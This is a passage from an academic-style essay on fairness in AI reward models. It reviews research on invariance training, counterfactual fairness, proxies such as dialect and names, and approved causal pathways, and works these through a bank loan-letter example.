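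These were instructions in a prompt, and training might work differently. Both scores rose in the five models the team could compare before and after instruction tuning, so ordinary training doesn't necessarily make a model ignore groups. Training for invariance is riskier. The strongest method Demir and colleagues tried left a model worse at different-treatment questions than ordinary reward training did.

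Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, warn of another drawback. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it safe and helpful. When they asked outright whether black goes with guilt, weapons and other negative things, biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with such words, biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where chance would give 50%. They argue that the trained model read the two words as colors, so its safeguards against racial bias did not activate. But when they replaced the colors with names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5% of pairings were biased. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the symbolism of colors rather than prejudice against people. The ambiguity may also matter less in a loan letter, which usually makes clear when "Black" describes the applicant.

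### Can a model tell which case it faces?

A developer could let the model decide whether group membership is relevant to a task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters and what follows from it. They prompted ten models to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. Of five prompting methods, this one gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

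The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the affirmative action questions show the drawback. The last column follows from Zhang and colleagues' reported overall accuracy.

| How the model answered | Correct on different-treatment questions | Correct on equal-treatment questions |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 77% | 44% |
| After a request to avoid bias and stereotypes | 5% | 100% |
| After deciding for itself whether groups matter | 90% | 14% |
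| After receiving the correct decision | 92% | 80% |
| After receiving the wrong decision | 42% | 12% |

When asked to avoid bias, the model treated the groups alike on almost every question. When it had to decide for itself whether groups mattered, it classified them as relevant in 96.7% of the questions, although they matter in only half. It did well on both kinds of question only when it was given the correct decision. On another benchmark, which asks which of two phrases is more harmful, the decision made little difference, with accuracy at 69.0% when it was correct and 68.4% when it was wrong.

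Training can improve a model's judgment about when to recognize group differences. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on questions labelled by whether a correct answer requires recognizing such a difference. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. The trained model was right on 97% of the normative questions but only 65% of the descriptive ones, perhaps because a labelling policy is easier to learn than facts about the world. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of appropriate responses rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

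The same training made some explanations worse. In one example, the model correctly concluded that a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but justified this by claiming that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations cut such cases by 72.6%. A reward model that checked only the conclusion would have scored the offensive answer highly.

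### Invariant, dependent and agnostic prompts

Before training, Demir and colleagues gave each of their 2,582 prompt pairs one of three labels. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the stated race or gender.

| Label | What the two responses should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice in the same tone, and assume the same ability | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
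| Dependent | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either use it or ignore it | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answer must list different people, if race or gender changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. Few pairs meet any of these conditions. Even among the 1,144 pairs drawn from HealthBench, a set of health questions, only 87 are dependent.

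The team, most of whom work at Meta, developed the labelling policy with domain experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then applied it to each pair. The policy requires anyone who labels a pair dependent to name the specific content that should differ, and it treats unclear cases as agnostic.

When Demir and colleagues train on a mixture of prompts, they push the two versions towards equal rewards only for invariant pairs. Dependent pairs keep the ordinary reward, because two good responses can differ in many ways and there is no formula for how they should differ. This leaves dependent prompts open to any stereotypes the reward model has learned. A woman with chest pain may need different medical information from a man, but the reward model could also favour a more soothing tone for her. The team's evaluation rubric penalizes such stereotyped tone, but it is not used in training.

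They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the rubrics or the dataset splits, "to avoid staking ground truth claims" about which prompts call for invariance. They acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable value judgments. Their caution is understandable, but the labels still shaped the trained models, and withholding the rubrics makes it harder for outsiders to challenge the judgments behind the results.

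### Allowed pathways

A label on the whole prompt is too coarse for the loan letter. It can rule out using the applicant's sex, but sex may also influence her income and whether she has taken a career break. Someone still has to decide whether the reward model may use either of these.

Kilbertus and colleagues offer a way to write that decision down. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". In the Berkeley case, the applicant's choice of department could be such a variable. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable. Unlike their rule for proxies, this rule forbids every path except those someone has approved.

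Suppose women's incomes average one unit less than men's, and each unit of income adds 0.5 to the margin for "approve". Suppose also that 30% of women and 10% of men have taken a career break, that a break lowers the margin by 0.8, and that breaks don't affect income. The average margin is then 0.66 lower for women, of which 0.50 comes through income and $0.8 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.16$ through career breaks. Swapping "she" for "he" doesn't change the margin, so the model counts as blind to gender. To equalize average margins, the bank would have to remove the whole 0.66. If it accepts income as a pathway but not career breaks, it must remove only the 0.16 that comes through breaks.

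The choice of approved pathways also connects this view to the criteria for comparing groups. Kilbertus and colleagues show that approving no pathways gives a causal counterpart of demographic parity, and approving only those through the true outcome, such as repayment, gives a causal counterpart of equalized odds. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes the choices in between as a spectrum. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains a related idea in US law, "business necessity", which can permit a firm to use a variable that acts as a proxy if it is relevant to the business.

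Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has named the resolving variables, data on attributes, features, outcomes and predictions can't in general show whether unresolved discrimination remains. This is because different causal models can produce the same data. The bank therefore needs a defensible account of how sex affects careers and incomes as well as a list of resolving variables.

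### Which dialect should the reply use?

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant in African American Language and asks how to apply for a loan. The reward model could favour a reply in her dialect, a reply in standard English, or neither. Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer towards standard English. They leave open what the models should do instead and call for work with the communities that speak the dialect.

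A reply in her dialect would treat her way of writing as normal, but it could also sound like mockery, especially if the assistant writes the dialect badly. Mire and colleagues used rule-based translation tools to produce African American Language for their tests. One of these tools had scored 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness with linguistics students who speak the dialect. Current language models may do better than fixed rules, but a reply can have the right meaning and still sound false.

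Always favouring standard English also has a drawback, because the customer can see that the assistant understands her dialect but will not use it. It may also give people only limited protection from prejudice, which is the usual argument for it. Mire and colleagues cite research suggesting that listeners can judge Black speakers harshly even when they follow the standard rules.

The task view suggests treating the content of a reply separately from its wording. The content should be invariant, so the user gets equally accurate and complete information about loans whichever dialect she uses. The reward model should be agnostic about wording unless she expresses a preference. If she asks for a reply in her dialect or a letter in formal standard English, it should favour what she asked for. This also avoids guessing her race, since the assistant relies only on her request.

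When a user hasn't asked for a reply in dialect, the best starting point is probably to score two replies equally if they differ only in dialect. But equal scores aren't neutral in effect, because a model that nearly always wrote standard English before training will continue to do so. Developers who want dialect replies to be a real option have to reward them when users ask. Developers would need to learn from dialect speakers how often they would ask for such replies and whether they would welcome them without asking.

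### Who writes the labels?

The main objection to this view is that it lets whoever writes the labels decide what counts as fair. In the affirmative action benchmark, for example, someone who shares VerBruggen's belief in colorblindness would say that every question calls for equal treatment. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers after the request to avoid bias look like a failure in the table above, but the same answers would probably earn close to full marks under those labels.

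Supporters can reply that every other view relies on labels too. Blindness amounts to labeling every prompt invariant, and demographic parity to approving no pathways. A bank that adopts either still makes a judgment about career breaks, but makes it for all cases at once and without having to defend it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) says that marking variables as proxies or as resolving means "making deliberate judgment calls", and argues for assessing fairness in context.

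This reply shows that someone has to make the judgments, but not that it should be developers. In practice, developers often have limited freedom, since, as *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* notes, social consensus and legal requirements usually fix the set of allowed pathways. This is largely true of lending, where a bank can't simply declare sex relevant, but much less true of a general assistant, since no law specifies whether advice before a blind date should differ for men and women.

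Where neither law nor consensus settles the matter, developers can at least publish their labels and reasons. Wang, Phan and colleagues do this, and let users leave out any benchmark whose values they reject. Developers can also test how much a disputed label changes the results. Demir and colleagues scored responses to their agnostic prompts twice, once treating the prompts as invariant and once as dependent, and their methods beat ordinary training both times. A bank could train one reward model that may use career breaks and another that may not, then count how many applicants would get different answers from the two.

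## Which proxies invariance removes and which it leaves

Whether an invariant reward model can still use a proxy depends on what it is invariant to. If it ignores only words that name a race, it can still give an applicant a lower score for writing in African American Language. Full invariance to race prevents this when the applicant's race is part of the reason they write that way.

### Sorting features by their causes

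Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a way to work out which features each kind of invariance rules out. They studied text classifiers, and Wang and colleagues later based their reward model penalty on this work. Let $T$ be the text, $Z$ the attribute and $L$ the label, which here is the rater's choice. Listing every feature of a text would be "a herculean task", so Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts by how each relates to $Z$ and $L$:

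- $T^{Z,\perp}$, as before, is the part that the attribute doesn't influence.
- $T^{Z \wedge L}$ is the part that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the rater, such as a dialect that raters dislike.
- $T^{L,\perp}$ is the part that doesn't influence the rater, such as a surname that nobody looks at.

An invariant score depends only on $T^{Z,\perp}$, but an ordinary reward model can use all three parts to predict raters' choices. Suppose raters see each applicant's race on the application form and mark Black applicants down. A surname then helps predict the raters' choices because it carries information about race, so the model can learn to penalize a surname even if no rater marked anyone down for it.

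A feature can also be correlated with race without being caused by it. Weerts and colleagues distinguish a proxy that the attribute causes from one that only shares a cause with it. For example, a family's home region might affect both the race of its members and the credit union they use. A letter that names the credit union is then evidence of the applicant's race, but she would have used the same credit union if her race had been different. The way applicants are selected can also create such correlations. If the bank recruits women through general advertising but men only through a farming association, nearly every man who applies will be a farmer, even if sex has no effect on who takes up farming.

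The table shows which features of a letter can still affect the score under three requirements that developers might impose.

| Feature | Score ignores words that name a race | Score is fully invariant to race | Score is statistically independent of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" or "white" | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dialect | Can affect it | No effect, if race shapes how people learn to speak | No effect |
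| First name | Can affect it | No effect, if race shapes which names parents choose | No effect |
| Credit union, linked to race only through region | Can affect it | Can affect it | No effect |

The last column assumes that effects don't cancel. Independence limits only their total, so a model could penalize a dialect and make up for it by rewarding another feature common in the same group.

Veitch and colleagues consider the case in the last row the main limitation of their method, which assumes that no common cause links $T^{Z,\perp}$ to the attribute. If one does, a penalty for dependence discards more information than invariance requires. But someone who judges a reward model by its results for each group would want the information about the credit union discarded too.

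### What an invariant score looks like in the data

Veitch and colleagues derive two independence conditions, and Wang and colleagues train for one of them. An invariant score must satisfy one or the other, depending on how the data were generated.

Suppose half the applicants of each sex are good risks, and a score depends only on whether an applicant is a good risk. The score then has the same distribution for both sexes, so $f(T) \perp Z$. Suppose also that raters approve all the good risks, half of the men who are bad risks, and none of the women who are bad risks.

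Among the approved applicants, however, all of the women are good and only two thirds of the men are. The approved women have a higher average score than the approved men, even though the model treats the sexes identically. This happens because the rater's choice depends on both sex and quality, which makes the two correlated among approved applicants.

Now suppose the raters are fair and approve exactly the good applicants, but the bank has lost half of the letters from men whom it declined. Two thirds of the remaining men are good, compared with half of the women, so an invariant score is higher for men on average. The scores still match among approved applicants, and also among declined ones:

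$$f(T) \perp Z \mid L.$$

Veitch and colleagues prove general versions of both conditions. If the text influences the label, and an unobserved common cause links the label to the attribute, an invariant score is independent of the attribute. Independence also holds in the diagram that Wang and colleagues use, where prejudice runs directly from the attribute to the rater's choice. If selection creates the link, the score is independent of the attribute only among cases with the same label. This result requires the link to be "purely spurious", which means the attribute and $T^{Z,\perp}$ together contain all of the text's information about the label. Independence among cases with the same label also holds when the label influences the text, as when a customer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it.

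Veitch and colleagues suggest that invariance could be the basic standard, and that the causal structure would determine whether to enforce demographic parity or equalized odds. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

Raters read a letter before they choose, so for a reward model the text influences the label. If the concern is prejudice, the right condition is plain independence. As the first example shows, a penalty that treats preferred and rejected responses separately would penalize even a perfectly invariant model. If the data has also been filtered based on both group and choice, neither condition necessarily holds.

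Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. They had planted a marker in the text that correlated with the score, such as "thexxxxx" for "the", and tested whether switching it changed the prediction. Here the score influences the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. It cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The unconditional penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions badly reduced accuracy. In a test on reviews without the marker, the team swapped positive and negative adjectives and found that the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

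### Equal distributions without invariance

A score can satisfy either condition without being invariant. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have a co-signer, and a model approves only the women with one and the men without one. It approves half of each sex, so approval is independent of sex. But if sex has no effect on who has a co-signer, every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they were of the other sex.

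In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) work out how much a model's answers can depend on sex even when it approves men and women at the same rate. If the model approves a share $q$ of each sex, the proportion of applicants whose answer would stay the same if their sex were changed can be anything from $|1-2q|$ to 1. At an approval rate of 50%, that could be nobody or everybody, while at 90% it is at least 80%, but only because so many people would be approved either way. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions is enough by itself to guarantee any minimum.

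Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a rule as odd as the one about co-signers. In the experiments by Veitch and colleagues, the matching penalty made models less sensitive to changes in individual texts. A bank can therefore treat independence as some evidence of invariance, but it would also need to test individual letters.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that in causal models with discrete variables, such as yes-or-no ones, an invariant function can almost never use a feature that the attribute influences. The exceptions require different influences to cancel exactly. If race affects everything in a letter, the only invariant reward model gives every applicant the same margin, which makes it useless. The bank would have to find features that race doesn't affect, or accept some of race's effects as legitimate.

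### How a deleted attribute comes back

Suppose half of the bank's applicants belong to a group that its raters mark down. Let $Z$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let $D$ be 1 for letters in a certain dialect. In the group, 60% of applicants write in the dialect, compared with 5% of the others. The applicants' quality is unrelated to either. The raters' margin for "approve" is

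$$m = \text{quality} - 0.5Z - 0.2D.$$

The average gap between the group and everyone else is then

$$-0.5 - 0.2\,(0.60 - 0.05) = -0.61.$$

The developers now delete $Z$, the line on the application form that states the applicant's group. If they keep the other weights unchanged, only the penalty for dialect remains, and the gap shrinks to $-0.2 \times 0.55 = -0.11$.

But developers normally train the model without the deleted information, and the weights then change. About 92% of the letters in the dialect come from the group, compared with 30% of the other letters. Dialect therefore raises the chance that an applicant belongs to the group by about 63 percentage points, and the best linear fit moves that share of the group penalty onto dialect:

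$$-0.2 - 0.5\,(0.923 - 0.296) \approx -0.51.$$

The gap is now $-0.51 \times 0.55 \approx -0.28$, or 46% of the original. (A real reward model fits choices rather than margins, so its numbers would differ somewhat.)

The average hides who benefits. The table shows how far each applicant's margin departs from quality alone.

| Applicant | Raters | $Z$ deleted, other weights kept | Refitted without $Z$ |
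|---|---|---|---|
| In the group, writes in the dialect | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| In the group, doesn't | −0.50 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Outside the group, writes in the dialect | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| Outside the group, doesn't | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

Refitting helps members of the group who write in standard English, but it does almost nothing for those who write in the dialect and makes things much worse for people outside the group who use it. The refitted model would pass any attribute-swap test because $Z$ is not one of its inputs. Training on swapped copies of each letter gives the same weights if every copy keeps the rater's original choice, because that choice still reflects the applicant's real group.

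In general, the share of the group penalty that survives refitting equals the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining features can explain. Here that share is 0.34, so the gap is $0.34 \times 0.5 + 0.11 = 0.28$. A real letter also contains a name, an address and perhaps a school. If these raised the explained share to 0.9 and the raters ignored them, the gap would be $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.11 = 0.56$, or 92% of the original. Deleting race can therefore have little effect when the reward model can infer it from the rest of the letter.

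Leaving out an attribute can even create unfairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer whose model uses only the car's color will overcharge them. If the model also uses each driver's race, it can correct for the part of the preference that comes from race. In a linear model, this is equivalent to using aggressiveness itself.

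Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, apply this idea by training a model with the attribute included, predicting each person's outcome under both values of the attribute, and averaging the two predictions. In the loan example, everyone loses 0.25 and dialect keeps its original weight of −0.2, so the gap is −0.11. Anthis and Veitch prove that the averaged prediction is counterfactually fair if the association between attribute and label is purely spurious. That condition fails in the loan example because raters react to the dialect itself, so the gap remains.

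They added a simulated attribute and biased labels to census income data, then tested the recipe on it. Accuracy on the biased data fell from 82.8% to 77.0%, but accuracy on unbiased data rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. Simply leaving out the attribute gave 81.1% on the unbiased data.

An independence penalty, by contrast, reduces both the weight on dialect and the gap to zero if the penalty is strong enough and the bank knows each applicant's true group. Quality keeps its full weight because it is unrelated to the group.

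A penalty based on mentions of the group, such as Wang and colleagues' keyword-list penalty, does not necessarily do this. Suppose few applicants state their group in the letter, and those who do write formally, so only 5% of them in each group use the dialect. Dialect then creates no difference between the sets of letters that the penalty compares. The penalty stops the model from using the keywords, but the weight on dialect can stay near −0.51 and the gap among all applicants near −0.28.

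If dialect doesn't predict repayment, the bank loses nothing by removing it. Suppose instead that $D$ marks a short credit history, which is as common in each group as the dialect was, and that the raters are right to subtract 0.2 for it. A strong penalty removes this weight too, so the bank can no longer distinguish a short history from a long one, even within the same group. It could keep the weight and equalize average margins by adding 0.11 for every member of the group with the lower average, but a supporter of blindness would object to scoring people by race. It could also accept credit history as a legitimate pathway and leave the gap of 0.11 in place.

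The case is harder when prejudice elsewhere makes repayment itself less likely, for instance because customers avoid a minority business owner. Under counterfactual fairness, the bank may not count this risk against the owner, even though the risk is real. Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness, acknowledges that such a borrower may struggle with debt. He suggests that government funds, charities or tax incentives for banks could help cover the cost of failure.

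### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The causal definition of invariance may seem to add nothing if, in practice, we achieve invariance by penalizing unequal distributions. Rosenblatt and Witter argue in two parts that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity.

A model is counterfactually fair if no applicant's score would change with her race. Its scores can then depend only on background factors that race doesn't affect. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that these factors must be independent of race, so the scores must have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves the same result for sex in university admissions, assuming that no hidden common cause links sex to the other variables. Under the same assumption about race, a bank that finds unequal score distributions across racial groups knows that its model isn't counterfactually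 fair.

The other half starts from a score that already satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter declare this score to be the background factor and have a new model output it unchanged. Their causal model gives race no effect on this factor, so the new model is counterfactually fair. Silva replies that treating a number as a cause doesn't make it a real one. In the co-signer example, one could define a trait that women have if they have a co-signer and men have if they don't, and declare that sex doesn't affect it. But changing an applicant's sex would still reverse the decision.

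Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting where the predictor comes without a causal model and they may build one of their choice. Read that way, their result is a useful warning that a developer who may choose any causal model can call any score with parity counterfactually fair. Her claim therefore means little until she defends the model.

Silva's own counterexample works with a less contrived rule than the one about co-signers. Suppose a bank scores each applicant by how far her income lies above or below the average for her sex, in standard deviations. If incomes follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution for both sexes. Take a woman who scores 1. What she would have scored as a man depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the incomes the same people would have as women and as men. Her expected score as a man is $\rho$, with a standard deviation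 of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\rho = 1$, her score stays at 1 and the rule is counterfactually fair. If $\rho = 0.5$, her expected score is only 0.5. We can't learn $\rho$ from any data, because nobody has both incomes.

Parity therefore guarantees counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, which experiments often can't check. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a different counterfactual, which redraws a person's luck, such as whether a noisy neighbor disturbed her homework, instead of holding it fixed. Counterfactual fairness in this sense is equivalent to parity among people who share a certain recovered characteristic. This version is easier to estimate, but it compares her with similar people instead of with a counterfactual version of herself.

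Anthis and Veitch ask under which conditions the notions coincide, and find that the answer depends on what went wrong with the data.

| Problem with the data | Loan example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Raters understate the quality of women's applications | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | The bank has lost letters from men it declined | Equalized odds |
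| Selection on the predictors | Whether people apply depends on their sex and their finances | Calibration |

In their simulations, the counterfactually fair model came within 0.004 of satisfying the matching criterion each time, while its gaps on the other two criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. Rater prejudice is a kind of measurement error, so this result also points to demographic parity for the bank, provided the attribute doesn't affect applicants' true quality.

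The equivalence assumes faithfulness, meaning that causal effects do not cancel exactly. This is reasonable for naturally occurring data, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is less safe for a model that developers have trained to make group distributions match, because that training can produce the cancellation. Silva makes a similar point about predictors built to satisfy parity. A reward model trained with an independence penalty is such a predictor, so a low penalty after training is weaker evidence of invariance than the same value in a model trained without the penalty.

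### Can race change while the person stays the same?

Full invariance assumes there is a fact about what an applicant would have written had she been white. Anthis and Veitch, who rely on such counterfactuals, admit they can be ambiguous. They imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court rates as high-risk, and ask what it would mean for him to be white. His parents might have been white, or only his more distant ancestors might have been different. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighborhood or in another one. Each version of his life could lead to a different risk score.

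*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that there is a more basic problem than ambiguity. A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats the two as separate things. It also assumes modularity, meaning that we could change one arrow without changing the rest of the diagram. The paper compares this with a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Mass and to believe in the Pope's infallibility. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does. These practices are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes no sense to ask what being Catholic does apart from all of them.

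They argue that sex and race work the same way. Part of being a woman in our society is that people expect women to choose some subjects and not others. Without such patterns, being female would have no more social significance than having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but few would call it discrimination in the usual sense. On this view, a method that removes everything associated with sex to isolate its "direct effect" also removes what makes sex discrimination wrong.

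For the loan letter, this means dialect may be part of what being Black means in the United States rather than a separate effect of it. Changing "Black" to "white" and leaving the dialect alone would then produce an unusual white applicant, not the same applicant without her race. A bank that penalizes the dialect might be acting on race directly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't claim that every such act is wrongful, since judging that also requires a moral theory. They want researchers to work out what makes up a category before debating which uses of it are fair.

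The difficulty is widely recognised. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that audit studies and fairness criteria concern what would happen if a person's race, and only her race, were different, and that this idea is hard to make precise. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) mostly criticises counterfactual fairness on technical grounds, but also says it is unclear how to interpret a counterfactual about race.

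Silva rejects the broader claim that race can't be a cause, calling it an "old favorite zombie". He points out that race may have many aspects, and that some of them could have effects even if there is no obvious way to change them all at once. He is right, but his point doesn't settle which aspects a bank should test. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) also defends treating traits that nobody can change as causes. It cites work that reinterprets their effects as the results of changing related things, much as Kilbertus and colleagues study names instead of race.

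Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives the most useful reply for reward models. He defines the effect of race on the person who makes the decision, not on the person it concerns. A prosecutor could read the file of a Black arrestee or the file of a different, white arrestee, and the effect is the difference between the two responses:

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v').$$

Here 1 and 0 stand for the arrestee's race, $v$ and $v'$ for everything else in the files, and $y$ for the prosecutor's response. $v$ and $v'$ can differ. An "all-else-equal" effect compares a Black and a white arrestee, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A "within-race" effect lets other traits vary as they do in society, so it might compare a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white one on the wealthy Upper East Side. Leavitt argues that both are proper causal effects because people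 count as Black or white based on their descent, not their neighborhood.

The choice between the all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect can change the conclusion. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive.

A reward model suits this approach because an auditor can give it any two letters, and scoring one doesn't affect how it scores the next. In the worked example, the raters' all-else-equal effect is −0.50 and their within-race effect is −0.61. For the model refitted without $Z$, the all-else-equal effect is zero and the within-race effect is −0.28. An attribute swap measures only the all-else-equal effect, so it would find no bias in this model.

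Leavitt's approach compares letters from different people, so it doesn't show what letter an applicant would have written had she been white. Full counterfactual invariance therefore remains open to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. But the bank can measure how its model responds to typical letters from each group without knowing what an applicant would have written had her race been different. It still has to decide which traits may vary between the letters, and Leavitt agrees that this choice depends on what we take a racial category to be.

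## What tests of reward models show about names, dialect and other cues

In the bank example, refitting the reward model without race left 46% of the gap, or 92% when the other features revealed more about race. Those numbers came from invented letters and raters. For real reward models, we need separate evidence that a name, dialect or other cue shifts the margin, that the shift persists after training for invariance, and that it harms someone. There is good evidence that cues shift scores, but much less for the other two claims.

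### Names after invariance training

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the shift survives. They trained reward models with and without the independence penalty on the 35,567 examples they had selected by demographic keyword. They measured discrimination with Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. The explicit version of these questions states the person's age, race and gender. The implicit version replaces race and gender with a name such as Wei Li or Carlos Reyes. Each score is a coefficient that measures how strongly an attribute affects the answers, with zero meaning no effect. The table shows the scores on the implicit version.

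| Training | Gender (from the name) | Race (from the name) | Age (stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

The unconditional penalty cut the average of the three scores from 0.224 to 0.107, and Wang and colleagues conclude that their method works especially well on implicit bias. But the implicit questions still give the person's age outright, and age accounts for 64% of the improvement. Gender accounts for 31% and race for 5%. If we average only the two attributes that depend on names, the unconditional penalty lowers the score by 31% and the conditional penalty raises it by 8%. (Wang and colleagues also give the conditional penalty an average of 0.158, but its three scores average 0.168.)

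The unconditional penalty reduced the race score only slightly, from 0.230 to 0.213. Critics of blindness would predict this, since the keyword lists contain words such as "black" and "asian" but no names. On the explicit questions, the same penalty cut the race score from 0.016 to 0.002.

However, the gender score fell by 61% even though the lists contain no women's names either, possibly because texts with the word "woman" often contain women's names too, so a penalty tied to the word also affects the names. A penalty tied to the race keywords may affect names less, because "black" and "white" often describe objects, and "chinese" and "indian" often describe food.

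The differences that all of these explanations try to account for may be noise. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, and one comparison suggests the scores are unstable. Both versions of the questions state the person's age, yet the ordinary model's age score is 0.261 on the implicit version and only 0.007 on the explicit one. If a change in wording can move a score that far, we can learn little from a fall of 0.017 for race. The two penalties also moved the gender score in opposite directions, which the theory does not predict.

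It is also unclear whether the scores describe the reward models or policies trained on their rewards. The first row of the table is a language model that had not yet been trained on any reward, so the other rows are probably policies. If so, the penalty could have removed the effect of names from the reward while the policy kept a bias it already had. If the scores are in log-odds, a race score of 0.213 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 55%, but the scores don't show which group benefits.

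The experiment therefore weakly supports the claim that invariance training leaves the effect of racial names in place, and gives some evidence against the same claim for gender. When GPT-4o compared answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts, the penalty had made little difference to their quality, so developers could probably extend it to names without making answers much worse.

### Dialect in the prompt and the reply

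Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to dialect. They started with RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and removed the coding tasks, which left 1,843 prompts. They then translated the prompts and responses into African American Language with two rule-based tools, one that changes grammar and one that changes spelling to reflect pronunciation.

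The 17 reward models picked the better response 70% to 89% of the time on the original texts. Every model did worse on the translations, by 1 to 7 percentage points (four on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

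A constant penalty for the dialect can't explain this drop, because both responses to a translated prompt are in the dialect and the penalty would cancel out. The models were worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Mire and colleagues suggest that the preference data contain too little African American Language. The dialect is also scarce in the data used earlier in training. Haq and Saldías cite a finding by Deas and colleagues that it makes up as little as 0.007% of documents in some of the large datasets used to train language models.

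An independence penalty might not fix this, because random scores for responses in the dialect can have the same distribution as accurate scores for those in mainstream English. Full counterfactual invariance would fix it, since each translated response would have to get the same score as the original.

Mire and colleagues also tested for dislike of the dialect by comparing the scores of paired texts. They report the average difference divided by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 is a large and consistent preference. On machine-translated text, all 17 models favoured mainstream English, with values from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly tweets, the results were mixed:

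| Text | Favoured mainstream English | Favoured African American Language | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 17 models | 0 | 0 |
| Written by people | 6 models | 9 models | 2 models |

One model, SOLAR, went from 0.47 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language.

There are good reasons to distrust both sets. The translation tools produce stilted text, which a reward model should score lower. The tweets don't look like a chatbot's replies, and the models had to score them without prompts. The machine-translated set started with mainstream English and converted it into the dialect, while most of the dialect texts in the other set are originals that people rewrote in mainstream English. A reward model that gave lower scores to reworked text of any kind would therefore score mainstream English higher in the first set and the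 dialect higher in the second, which is roughly what happened.

Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how closely each text resembled African American Language. Among human-written texts, closer resemblance correlated with lower scores from nine models and higher scores from eight.

Dialect therefore shifts the scores of nearly every model, but the claim that reward models generally disfavour African American Language rests on machine-translated text. The finding that models steer conversations towards mainstream English has the same weakness. The average preference for a mainstream reply was about 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English and 0.57 when it was in the dialect. Both replies answer the same prompt, so these differences are margins and would affect training. But translation tools produced all the dialect replies, and a policy would learn to avoid bad imitations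 of the dialect whether or not the reward model also scored authentic dialect lower.

### Stated identities

Kumar and colleagues avoided the translation problem by comparing responses that are identical apart from an opening sentence such as "I am a woman." They trained one reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, on comments from Reddit's legal advice forum. It picked the response with "I am a woman." over the one with "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." over "I am white." 79% of the time.

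These percentages may overstate the bias. The two responses are otherwise identical, so even a tiny difference in score will decide every choice if it always goes in the same direction. The size of the bias is easier to judge when the prefixes are added to responses that differ in quality. Without prefixes, the model picked the better response 79% of the time. The table shows how adding them changed that figure.

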